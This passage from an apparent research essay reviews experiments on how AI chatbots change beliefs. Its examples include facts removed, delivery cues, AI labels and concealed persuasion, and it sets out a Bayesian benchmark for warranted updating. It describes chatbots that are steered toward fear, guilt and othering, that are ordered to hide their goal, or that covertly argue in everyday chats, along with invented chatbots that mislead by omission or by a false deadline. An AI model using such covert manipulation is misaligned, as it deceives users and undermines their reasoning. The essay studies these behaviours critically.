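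The two measurement variants tested whether the way beliefs were rated had affected the results. One left supporting details out of the rated sentence. If the sentence said that the moon landing was faked because the flag waved, a participant might lower their rating after learning about the rod that held the flag out, while still believing in the hoax. The other asked for the rating earlier, to check whether writing out the evidence had distorted people's starting point. Neither change made a detectable difference.

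These null results are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Each variant had between 127 and 164 participants, so a comparison with the baseline could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is 53 to 63 per cent of the baseline effect. The Overt version's shortfall of 1.8 points is compatible with anything from a true loss of 6 points to a gain of 2.5. If knowing the AI's aim reduced its effect by a quarter, this experiment would probably have missed the reduction. On average, the six variants that kept the evidence did slightly better than the baseline, so it is unlikely that all of them were much less effective.

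Removing one feature at a time can also miss the effects of features that substitute for each other. If a friendly tone and an appearance of neutrality both lower people's guard, removing only one may change little even if removing both would change a lot. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove features in combination.

Study 2 randomly assigned 903 people to three groups and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the full conversation and by 1.4 points in a control group that chatted with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. It fell by 11.8 points in a third group, who read a single message from the AI tailored to the reasons they had given and could not reply. After subtracting the control group's change, the single message had about 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101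 per cent. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on rapport built over several exchanges. More people dropped out of the full conversation than out of the other groups (5.1 per cent, against 0.8 for the single message), but the results barely changed when the researchers assumed that every dropout's belief had stayed the same.

### How the chatbot argued without evidence

The No Facts instructions ruled out reasoning as well as facts. They told the AI not to use "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations, and/or reason-based persuasion strategies", and to make clear that it thought the theory was false. To see what it did instead, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rate the AI's opening message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which they grouped into five broader ones.

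Compared with the baseline, the No Facts messages scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence and 0.8 lower on citing sources and experts. They scored 1.8 higher on stories and metaphors and 0.6 higher on appeals to empathy. In 91 per cent of them, the AI asked the participant to think about other people, such as the victims and first responders of 11 September. Rapport stayed the same. The instructions therefore replaced one kind of rhetoric with another, and the 7-point loss is the combined effect of both changes. Some of it could come from stories that people found irritating or irrelevant.

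In another variant, Just-the-Facts, the messages scored 1.4 standard deviations lower than the baseline on rapport and about the same on evidence, and belief fell just as far. The Concise messages scored about as low on rapport and slightly lower on evidence, again with no detectable reduction in their effect on belief. The No Facts conversations averaged about 830 words, longer than the Concise ones, so brevity can't explain why they failed.

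The baseline AI made about 26 factual claims per conversation, of which 12 or 13 were specific and checkable, such as the claim that the steel in the Twin Towers reached a particular temperature. The No Facts AI made about seven, of which fewer than one on average was specific and checkable. But across nearly 2,000 conversations from the two studies, those with a greater number of specific claims did not produce larger falls in belief. Belief fell more in conversations with a higher share of claims about what would follow if the theory were true, for example that thousands of people would have had to keep a secret for 50 years. It fell less in conversations with a higher share of moral and political claims. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply give in to a large number of details, although the researchers did not assign the mix of claims at random.

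The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through a measured intermediate step. Here the cause was the instructions the AI received, and the intermediate steps were its scores on the five strategies. A rise of one standard deviation in the score for facts and evidence was associated with an extra 4.9-point fall in belief, and the same rise for sources and experts with an extra 3.2-point fall. The estimates for rapport, stories and empathy were close to zero.

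The model's estimates for the No Facts version look odd, though. They imply that the loss of evidence and the other changes in strategy should have made the version 16 points less effective, 11 of them through facts and evidence alone, but it was only about 8 points less effective overall. A leftover "direct effect" of nearly 8 points in the opposite direction makes up the difference. The No Facts messages scored so far below the others on evidence that the model had to extrapolate beyond the range where it had much data. A more general problem is that the AI may have used more evidence with participants who gave it specific, checkable stories, and those people may have been easier to correct anyway. The random assignment to No Facts is therefore much better evidence that the factual case mattered than the mediation estimates are.

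Participants' accounts support this. After the second rating in Study 1, people whose belief had fallen wrote a sentence or two about what had persuaded them, and everyone else wrote why they had not been persuaded. GPT-4o coded the answers. Persuaded participants mostly named facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. About 35 per cent of people in the seven versions with evidence praised the AI's facts or logic, compared with 5 per cent in the No Facts group. In that group, 24 per cent complained that the AI had gone off topic or stayed superficial, compared with 4 per cent in the other groups. One of them wrote that "it kind of just reverted back to its message of not questioning the unknown."

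The coding model made some mistakes, such as counting a complaint about missing evidence as praise for evidence. People who have to explain a change of mind may also cite facts because facts are a respectable reason. Their accounts show what they thought had persuaded them, which may differ from what actually persuaded them.

### The 3.8 points that were left

The smallest effect in Study 1 is the most interesting one for a bypass test. Belief still fell by 3.8 points, about a third of the baseline effect, after conversations in which the AI was supposed to offer no reasons. An earlier preprint, *Just the facts*, which covered 1,297 people, described this version's result as a "null effect". The later paper reports it as a small but statistically significant fall.

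It is unclear how much of the fall the AI caused, because Study 1 had no untreated control group. Everyone in the analysis had rated their theory at 50 or above, and some had probably given a slightly higher rating than usual for them, so their second rating would tend to drift back down whatever happened in between. In Study 2, the control group fell by 1.4 points. If the same drift occurred in Study 1, the No Facts conversation accounts for about 2.4 points of the fall and the baseline conversation for about 9.5, so the No Facts conversation had roughly a quarter of the baseline's effect. The No Facts fall of 3.8 points has a margin of 1.4 to 6.3, so after subtracting the drift, the effect could be anything from nothing to about 5 points. The correction is also rough because Study 2 used a different model and a sample balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

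Even if the 2.4-point effect is real, it needn't have bypassed anyone's reasoning. Participants learned that an advanced AI thought their theory was false, and someone who believes that such systems are well informed has a reason to become less sure. The effect of the full treatment was larger among people who trusted AI more. When the researchers pooled Study 2 with their two earlier experiments, the AI's evidence reduced belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust in AI and by 17.4 among people with fairly high trust. They left the No Facts version out of their trust analyses, so those analyses don't show whether trust also explains the effect that remained in that version.

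The AI also made arguments despite the ban. One participant believed that an ancient group secretly runs modern society. The AI asked them to think how hard it is to keep a secret among a few friends, and then to imagine keeping one across the world for centuries. Their rating fell from 75 to 50. This analogy is also a good argument against large conspiracies. Another participant thought the US government had orchestrated the 11 September attacks. The AI spoke of the heartache of the victims' families and said that letting go of unsupported claims would honour them. The participant's rating stayed at 60. The second message fits the idea of bypassing reason much better than the first. The researchers chose these excerpts as illustrations, so the excerpts don't show which kind of message worked better overall, but they do show that the No Facts version contained some reasons.

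To find out whether the remainder came from reasons, a tester would need to split it further. One group could be told only that the AI considers the theory false, with no stories or appeals. If their belief also fell by 2.4 points, the stories and appeals had added nothing, and whether the remainder came from reasons would depend on whether people can reasonably rely on an AI's opinion.

### Election chatbots without facts

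Conspiracy theories are an unusual target for persuasion because the facts are mostly on one side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) removed the facts from arguments about whom to vote for. In their experiments, people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. They rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

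The researchers compared people who talked to a chatbot arguing for one candidate with people who talked to a chatbot arguing for the other. Any change that would have happened anyway affects both groups, so it cancels out. The gap between the groups includes the persuasive effect of both chatbots, so it is roughly twice the effect of one.

In the American experiment, with 2,306 participants before the 2024 presidential election, the gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups was 2.9 points. It was about 10 points in both Canada and Poland, where the researchers also tested a version of the chatbot without facts. This version still had to be positive and respectful and use analogies and metaphors, but also "keep it general" and avoid specific facts about the candidate's qualifications or policies.

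| Experiment | Gap with facts | Gap without facts | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2025 (1,530 people) | 10.0 points | 4.2 points | 41% |
| Poland, 2025 (2,118 people) | 9.9 points | 2.2 points | 22% |

The loss was statistically significant in both countries. In Poland the researchers also tried making the chatbot's messages less personal, which reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. When the chatbot promoting Karol Nawrocki could not use facts, his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent, Rafał Trzaskowski. Perhaps a vague case for a candidate makes people suspect that no better case exists.

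As in the conspiracy study, the instructions removed several things at once. The no-facts prompt dropped the ordinary prompt's requests for "compelling arguments" and for replies to the voter's concerns. According to the language models the researchers used to code the conversations, the no-facts chatbots used less evidence, asked voters fewer thought-provoking questions and answered fewer objections in advance. They still made some factual claims. The experiment therefore didn't isolate the effect of removing facts, because it also removed much of the argument.

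The two sets of experiments gave similar results even though the topics, countries and several of the AI models differed. Between about a fifth and two fifths of the effect remained without specific facts. A developer could use that range to compare a new chatbot with existing ones, as long as they used a similar prompt to take the facts out.

### Needing facts and weighing them

These results show that the AI needed a factual case to have most of its effect in these conversations, so it did not succeed mainly through charm, flattery or emotional pressure. But they don't show that people weighed the facts well. Someone might take specific details as a sign of expertise and accept the conclusion without considering whether the details bear on it. Removing the facts would then remove the effect, just as it would if the person had examined each one.

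Some of the evidence suggests that participants did more than that. The Concise AI made a third fewer claims than the baseline and was no less persuasive, which counts against the idea that people simply responded to quantity. Costello and colleagues also used a model with web search to label how well founded each participant's theory was. Among the 906 people in Study 1 whose theories were labeled false or mostly false, belief fell by 13.4 points in the baseline and by 2.9 without facts. Facts therefore added about 10 points to the drop in this group, compared with about 7 in the whole sample. They appear to have helped the AI more when it was arguing for the truth, as they should if people were judging them sensibly.

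In data from one of the 2024 experiments, the effect was also larger among people who say that beliefs should change with the evidence. It was about 20 points for those fairly high on this trait and 12 for those fairly low. But participants answered the questions measuring this trait about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded may have led some of them to describe themselves as open-minded. The researchers ran both analyses after seeing the data.

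The election experiments are less reassuring. Lin and colleagues had an AI system score the accuracy of the chatbots' claims out of 100. In Poland, claims for Nawrocki scored about 6 points lower than claims for Trzaskowski, yet each chatbot moved people 5.2 points towards its candidate. A 6-point difference in accuracy may be too small to affect persuasion, so this is weak evidence that people couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the American experiment, claims for Trump scored about 22 points lower than claims for Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the chatbots as equally persuasive whether or not they were telling the truth. Commenting on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned of AI "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

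AIhub quotes David Rand, who worked on both the conspiracy and the election experiments, as saying that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The chatbot that truthfully compared the monthly payments on the two loans but left out the fee misled in this way. If experimenters forbade it to mention payments, it would have no argument for loan B and its effect would vanish. A tester who took the lost effect as a sign of honest persuasion would clear a misleading chatbot.

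Lies cause a similar problem, depending on what the tester removes. The chatbot with the midnight deadline persuades people with a false factual claim. If it were instructed to avoid all facts, it would have to drop the deadline too. Borrowers would stop switching, and the chatbot would look as though it had been persuading them with evidence. To expose it, the tester would have to remove only the facts that bear on which loan is better and leave in everything else, including the deadline. This chatbot never used any such facts, so it would persuade people just as well without them. A tester therefore has to decide which facts count as reasons before running the experiment, much as a tester comparing strong and weak arguments has to decide what makes an argument weak.

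A more careful experiment would replace the relevant facts instead of deleting them. One group of borrowers could hear the total costs, while another heard equally specific but irrelevant facts, such as the year each bank opened and the number of its branches. The two conversations would have the same length, tone and density of detail. If only the costs persuaded people, their response would depend on what the facts meant. Costello and colleagues similarly propose varying the amount, selection, specificity and sourcing of the evidence separately.

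The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour, including whether people signed a petition. Instructing the AI to use information changed attitudes more than other instructions did, but had no such advantage in changing behaviour. In one study, an information-heavy strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to act. The conditions in which people reported learning more also produced larger changes in attitude (a correlation of 0.85), but not in behaviour (−0.16). Taking the facts away from the AI might therefore sharply reduce its effect on attitudes but barely change its effect on behaviour.

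## Changing the delivery while the content stays the same

The no-facts experiments removed a chatbot's evidence but let it keep talking. Experimenters can also do the reverse and keep every claim and piece of evidence while changing a single delivery cue, such as the warmth of the wording or the name on the message. If one version then changes beliefs more than the other, the reasons can't explain the difference, because both groups received the same ones.

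Suppose two groups of borrowers learn the interest rates and total costs of the two loans, along with the €400 fee on loan B. One group reads these facts in a plain note, and its rating of loan A rises by 9 points. The other group gets them from a friendly chatbot that greets each borrower and praises their question, and its rating rises by 14 points. In this invented example, an experimenter could attribute 5 of the 14 points to the chatbot's manner.

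The other 9 points remain unexplained. The comparison can't detect the effect of anything both versions share. If the note and the chat window both carry a well-known bank's logo, some borrowers in each group may be deferring to the bank. The test measures the influence of the cue the experimenters varied, which may be only part of the influence that bypasses people's reasoning.

### Holding the content still

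Experimenters usually write the content once and then rewrite it in each style. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on people who search for information with chatbots, the researchers first had a neutral chatbot answer each question. A warm chatbot then rewrote those answers, because it might have chosen different facts if it had answered from scratch. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and added emotional words and emojis. Experimenters can check a rewrite like this by splitting both versions into separate claims and confirming that each claim appears in the other version with the same figures and degree of certainty.

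A check that the content stayed the same has to be fine enough to notice missing reasons. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 challenge Americans' political views in four different ways. To show that the core arguments were the same each time, they had a model summarize each text's argument in one sentence, converted the sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and plotted them. The four sets overlapped strongly, even though one was a "motivational interview", in which the AI offered no new information or arguments and only drew out what participants already thought. A check that can't distinguish this interview from an argument could also miss an omitted fee.

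The same claims can affect people differently depending on how they are presented. If one chatbot mentions the €400 fee in its first sentence and another in its ninth, a borrower who stops reading after the third sentence learns about the fee only from the first chatbot. Calling €400 "a hefty fee" adds a judgment to the fact.

Confidence is especially hard to separate from content, because "loan A will cost less" and "loan A will probably cost less" are different claims. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) mentions an experiment in which people agreed less with an AI search engine's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. They may have been responding sensibly to that uncertainty.

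In live conversation, changing a chatbot's delivery can also change the content. People may ask a friendly chatbot more questions, and its replies then contain more facts. Researchers can limit this by giving everyone the same questions to ask, or they can keep the chatbot the same and change only what people learn about it.

### Who people think is talking

A source label is the easiest cue to isolate, because experimenters can change it without changing the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave people messages about public policies and told them that an AI wrote the text, that a human wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Among the people who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on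 how far their views shifted, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison in conversation. Its 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, and an AI argued against it with facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI tool and others a human expert, and separately varied whether the AI used a human-like conversational tone. Belief fell in every group, with no significant differences between them.

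Earlier results were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. People can be moved by an argument they judge unpersuasive, which may explain part of the disagreement between results.

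An AI label can also make people more open to a message. In four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, described in Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, everyone read the same message against their own position on a policy. People who thought an AI had written it were more receptive, more willing to share it and look for further information, and less hostile to the other side. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. These outcomes concern openness, and people can become more open to a message without changing their minds.

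*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the cleanest test of whether an AI label changes how much a chatbot persuades people. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, while another saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The server running the chatbot never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot could not adapt to them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 with it.

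To show that the experiment hadn't just missed an effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test. In this kind of test, researchers decide beforehand how small an effect must be to count as negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set the limit at 3.7 points. The estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, with a plausible range of about −2 to 2.

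The label probably failed because people already thought they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent of participants said they had talked to one, and nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. This result can't show whether people discount an AI's arguments, because the label barely changed who they thought was talking. Testers should check that a cue has changed what people perceive before concluding that it doesn't matter.

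### Tailored messages and live conversation

Argyle and colleagues tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it adapts its message to the person or draws them into a conversation. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and another on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. Each participant in the persuasion groups received one of four approaches: a generic message, a message adapted to their traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument or a six-turn interview. Most of these approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups.

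Neither the adapted message nor the live argument clearly beat the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect a gain of about 2 points, so any advantage was probably small. The interview was often the weakest approach, and on immigration it had no detectable effect on attitudes. That fits the no-facts experiments, which were also interactive but left out the arguments.

Adapting a message can change its content, though. Argyle and colleagues told the AI to use information about a participant to make the strongest argument for that person, so it may have given a teacher and a retired soldier different reasons. If the adapted messages had been more persuasive, the study could not have shown whether people were responding to better-chosen reasons or to the feeling that the message was for them. They weren't more persuasive, so the ambiguity matters less.

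*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) compared live Telegram chats with written paragraphs, in Hebrew, on five questions of Israeli policy. People who chatted with a bot changed 19.2 per cent of their answers, against 18.4 per cent for people who only read a paragraph written by one. Each group had 50 people, and the 99.9 per cent intervals for both figures ran from below 1 per cent to about 37 per cent. The bot also wrote its replies during the chat, so the two groups did not see the same arguments. The study is weak evidence that format makes no difference, although larger experiments by Argyle and colleagues also suggest this.

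### Warmth and flattery

Yazan and colleagues controlled the arguments more tightly. They told 407 people in Britain about a proposed flood barrier for Harborview, a fictional city that floods. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve that budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then asked an AI assistant a prepared set of questions, and it argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, participants made the decision and rated their confidence again.

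The assistant used the same pre-written arguments with everyone. In its warm version, it opened by praising the question and added emojis. In its customized version, it said it would explain things using the person's job, studies or hobbies, and drew its analogies from them. A quarter of participants got both features and a quarter got neither. The table compares how far each version lowered confidence in the experts.

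| Assistant | Effect compared with the plain version | People who lost confidence in the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | More than 50% |
| Warm | 7.2 points smaller | About 44% |
| Customized | 7.1 points smaller | About 44% |
| Warm and customized | 3.6 points smaller (not statistically significant) | More than 50% |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Emojis and praise may have made the warm one seem less competent, and its analogies, which had nothing to do with the budget, may have diluted its arguments. Either way, the same arguments had different effects when worded differently, so people were responding to something besides the reasons. No version is free of cues, however. A sober tone can make an assistant seem competent, which may explain some of the plain version's advantage.

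With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects about a third larger than the ones in the table, and significant results from undersized experiments tend to be exaggerated. The content also didn't stay entirely the same. Customized answers were about 21 words longer, and both features made the text easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither warmth nor customization had a significant effect by itself, although each feature still offset the other. Length and readability changed along with the features, so the adjustment can't separate their effects from those of warmth and customization.

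Between 54 and 60 per cent of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no detectable difference among the four versions. Delivery therefore appeared to affect people's confidence but not their decisions, so a tester's conclusion about whether it matters here would depend on which of the two they measured.

Yazan and colleagues added warmth to fixed arguments, but developers often train it into a model. Ibrahim and colleagues, whom Yazan's team cites, found that such training can make a model less accurate and more inclined to flatter users. A developer who compares a warm model with its predecessor is therefore probably comparing different content as well. Only an experiment that rewrites the same content in a different tone can show how much of the difference comes from tone.

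### Length, storytelling and voice

Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in a 2025 study that people tend to overestimate how accurate a language model is when it explains its answers. Longer explanations also raised people's trust, though the answers were no more accurate. People may therefore treat length as a sign of accuracy, although longer explanations usually contain more claims too. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably weaken their effect.

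Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations written as prose instead of the lists of factors that older systems would give. Their 320 participants read short profiles of real people and judged whether each one had passed a school course or earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. All the explanations for a given profile supported the same prediction, and their average length and reading level were similar across styles.

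People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. More persuasive wording did not increase this further, and the extreme style, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, seemed to have slightly less effect than the neutral one. Accuracy did not change in any group. Much of the increase with explanations came on profiles where the AI's prediction was wrong, so the explanations did not help people tell good predictions from bad ones.

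This experiment held the conclusion constant but not every reason, because the model wrote each explanation separately and may have stressed different facts about the person. Comparing an explanation with no explanation doesn't test delivery, since an explanation adds reasons. The accuracy results are still useful. The explanations increased agreement but didn't make people better at judging when to agree, and a persuasion score would show only the increase.

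There is less evidence on voice. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, describes an experiment in which an AI telephoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the results depended on the topic and on the person called. A voice's gender has no bearing on whether a policy is good, so a large difference would have been a clear sign that something other than the reasons given influenced people. The result provides little evidence about other features of speech, such as a hurried or soothing tone.

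### When the content changes too

The Google DeepMind evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues lacks this control, because the model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote its own arguments both with and without instructions to manipulate. In the policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one of the eight manipulative cues in 30.3 per cent of responses when the model had those instructions (the steered version) and in 8.8 per cent when it did not. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means casting some group as outsiders or villains.

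Making the model manipulate more than three times as often did not detectably change more minds about policy, though both versions were more persuasive than the cards with one-sided information. In finance, steering led more people to strengthen a view they already held, but no more people to cross to the other side. In health, it led more people to cross. But the researchers had validated their judge only on policy conversations and did not measure the cues in finance or health, so they don't know how much more the model manipulated there.

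The instructions could change the model's arguments as well as its tone. False promises were among the eight cues, and only the unsteered version was told not to deceive. A model that uses its replies to frighten people also has less room for arguments. Steering might therefore have added some persuasion through fear and lost an equal amount by crowding out evidence, which would look like no effect overall. To separate these effects, experimenters would have to insert the cues into a fixed set of arguments.

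The researchers also found that people changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those with othering or attempts to make them doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't show that frightening people backfires, since a model may turn to fear or guilt when someone is already resisting. The researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

Delivery may even have affected the control groups. Their information cards did unusually well in health, where the experimenters presented them as reviews from a focus group, rather than as analysts' opinions, as in finance, or summaries of search results, as in policy. The researchers suggest that people may have found the reviews more appealing, which would make the AI look weaker in health than it was. Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons,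 so a cue that has no effect on British participants might still affect Indian ones.

### Hiding the purpose

Several definitions of manipulation depend on people not knowing what someone is trying to do to them. Experimenters can vary this knowledge as a delivery cue while keeping the argument the same. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this with one more group, which saw the same card with the AI label and quotes from the chatbot's instructions. The quotes included the policy it would argue for, its method of persuasion and its orders to conceal the goal.

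Among participants who saw the chatbot's instructions, its effect fell to 6.3 points, about half its size in the other groups. The estimated effect was smaller for all 60 policies. These participants argued back more, felt colder towards the chatbot and rated the conversation as more manipulative, although the chatbot and its instructions were the same. They didn't get significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages, so leaving early doesn't explain the smaller effect.

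About half of the chatbot's influence therefore depended on people not knowing its instructions, which supports the view that concealment helps a persuader. But the drop doesn't show that the participants who weren't told had stopped reasoning. Someone who learns that an adviser has orders to promote one policy has good reason to suspect that it is leaving out the other side, but may also overreact and dismiss sound evidence. The experiment has no measure of how far the evidence should have moved anyone, so we can't tell whether the participants who were told discounted it too much.

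Everyone had already heard that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people without the card had a clue about its purpose. The card added several details, above all the instruction to hide the goal, which would make most people wary of any adviser. This may be why the reduction was so much larger than in the conspiracy experiments, where telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, though that comparison was imprecise.

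Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied concealment in everyday chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

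Eight weeks of covert arguing shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert shift was 1 percentage point and the open shift was 21. A chatbot that hides its purpose can argue only when a relevant topic comes up, and economic policy may seldom come up while people are asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. A chatbot that is open about its purpose can spend the whole conversation on the subject.

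The two versions therefore differed in how much argument people received, how recently they received it, and whether they knew about it. The experiment shows that concealment alone did not give a chatbot much power over people's politics. It doesn't show that a hidden argument is weaker than the same argument made openly, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest the opposite. A definition of manipulation that depends on hidden influence would still count the covert chatbot as more manipulative, although it changed far fewer minds.

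Covert influence may be stronger on subjects that come up easily in conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgments after conversations with a chatbot designed to steer them. The 53 participants rated this chatbot and a neutral one about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers concluded that participants had not noticed the influence. That inference is shaky because people can find two speakers equally convincing and still know that one is pushing a position, and a sample of 53 could miss a moderate difference in ratings. Asking participants what they thought each chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

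### Reading a difference, or the lack of one

When a cue does change people's beliefs, testers still have to ask whether it was a legitimate sign of reliability. A borrower who trusts a cost comparison more when it comes from an independent financial adviser than when it comes from the bank selling the loan is using relevant information. Emojis and the gender of a voice have no such connection with the truth of a claim, so a persuasive effect from them is better evidence of bypassed reasoning than an effect from the source's label.

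When changing a cue has no measurable effect, testers have learned only about that cue, and only to within the experiment's margin of error. Suppose that a chatbot's warmth, speed, fluency, length, confidence and label each add 2 points to its effect. An experiment with 500 people per group has a margin of about 3 points and would usually miss each of them. Testers could run six separate experiments and find no significant effect in any of them, even though the chatbot's delivery adds 12 points in total.

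Cues can also offset each other, as warmth and customization did in the flood experiment. Six cues with two settings each make 64 combinations, too many to test with live participants. A tester could instead compare the chatbot's complete delivery with a plain list of the claims it made. If the list persuades people as well as the chatbot does, the chatbot's delivery had no net effect, though a warm tone that helped and a rambling one that hurt may have cancelled each other out.

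## Comparing belief change with what the evidence warrants

The experiments on argument strength, missing facts and delivery compare one group with another, so they can't show whether people changed their beliefs more than the evidence warranted. That requires a standard for how much the evidence should change someone's mind. The Bayesian benchmark is such a standard. It is the belief a person should reach by applying probability theory to their starting belief and the evidence. If a chatbot's users move well past that belief, something besides the evidence may have influenced them.

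### Bayes' rule and the test it yields

The benchmark comes from Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. The rule is simplest when we express beliefs as odds. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of a claim gives it odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule then reads:

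posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the belief before the evidence, and the posterior odds describe the belief after it.

Suppose a borrower is comparing two variable-rate loans, C and D, and is 80 per cent sure that C will cost less over five years. A chatbot argues for D and shows the borrower a published forecast that D will cost less. The borrower thinks such forecasts are right four times in five, so the chance of seeing this forecast was 80 per cent if D will cost less and 20 per cent if C will. The likelihood ratio for the borrower's claim about C is therefore 1/4. Multiplying the prior odds of 4 by 1/4 gives even odds, so the evidence warrants 50 per cent confidence that C will cost less.

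Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100 borrowers in this position, C would be cheaper for 80 and D for 20. The forecast would wrongly predict that D is cheaper for 16 of the 80, and correctly predict it for 16 of the 20. Of the 32 borrowers given a forecast for D, half would still be right that C is cheaper.

The test follows directly from the rule:

1. Before the conversation, the testers ask the borrower how sure they are that C will cost less.
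2. They ask how probable the chatbot's evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and divide one answer by the other to get the likelihood ratio.
3. They multiply the prior odds by this ratio to find the warranted belief.
4. After the conversation, they ask the borrower again and compare the answer with the warranted belief.

Suppose the borrower ends up 69 per cent sure. The odds have fallen from 4 to about 2.2, when they should have fallen to 1. Testers express this change as a share of the warranted change using the logarithm of the odds, because a given piece of evidence shifts it by the same amount wherever someone starts. This isn't true of percentage points, since a likelihood ratio of about 1.04 lifts someone from 50 to 51 per cent, but lifting them from 98 to 99 takes a ratio of about 2. The natural logarithm of the borrower's odds fell from 1.39 to 0.80, when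 it should have fallen to zero. The borrower therefore moved 0.59 out of a warranted 1.39, which gives an updating ratio of 0.42.

The table shows other beliefs the same borrower might have ended up with, and how strong the forecast would have had to be to justify each one.

| Final belief that C will cost less | How many times likelier the evidence would have to be if D were cheaper | Updating ratio |
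|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 (no evidence) | 0 |
| 69% | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 20% | 16 | 2 |
| 10% | 36 | 2.6 |

A borrower whose belief falls to 10 per cent has reacted as if the forecast were nine times stronger than they judged it to be. The chatbot's confidence, its flattery or an invented deadline could have caused the extra change, but there are also innocent explanations. The chatbot may have mentioned other evidence that the testers forgot to ask about. The borrower may have answered the question about forecasts carelessly, or may have treated the chatbot as an expert whose opinion was further evidence beyond the forecast.

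The ratio is also unstable when the evidence is weak. If the borrower thinks the forecast is only 1.1 times as likely when D is cheaper as when it isn't, a drift from 80 to 75 per cent gives an updating ratio of 3, and people's ratings can easily drift that much between two questions. Testers should therefore estimate the ratio across many people instead of accusing a chatbot of manipulation from one borrower's answers.

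### What a chatbot's word is worth

The forecast came from outside the chatbot. If the chatbot had only asserted that D will cost less, the strength of that assertion as evidence would depend on how likely the chatbot was to say the same thing if D were going to cost more.

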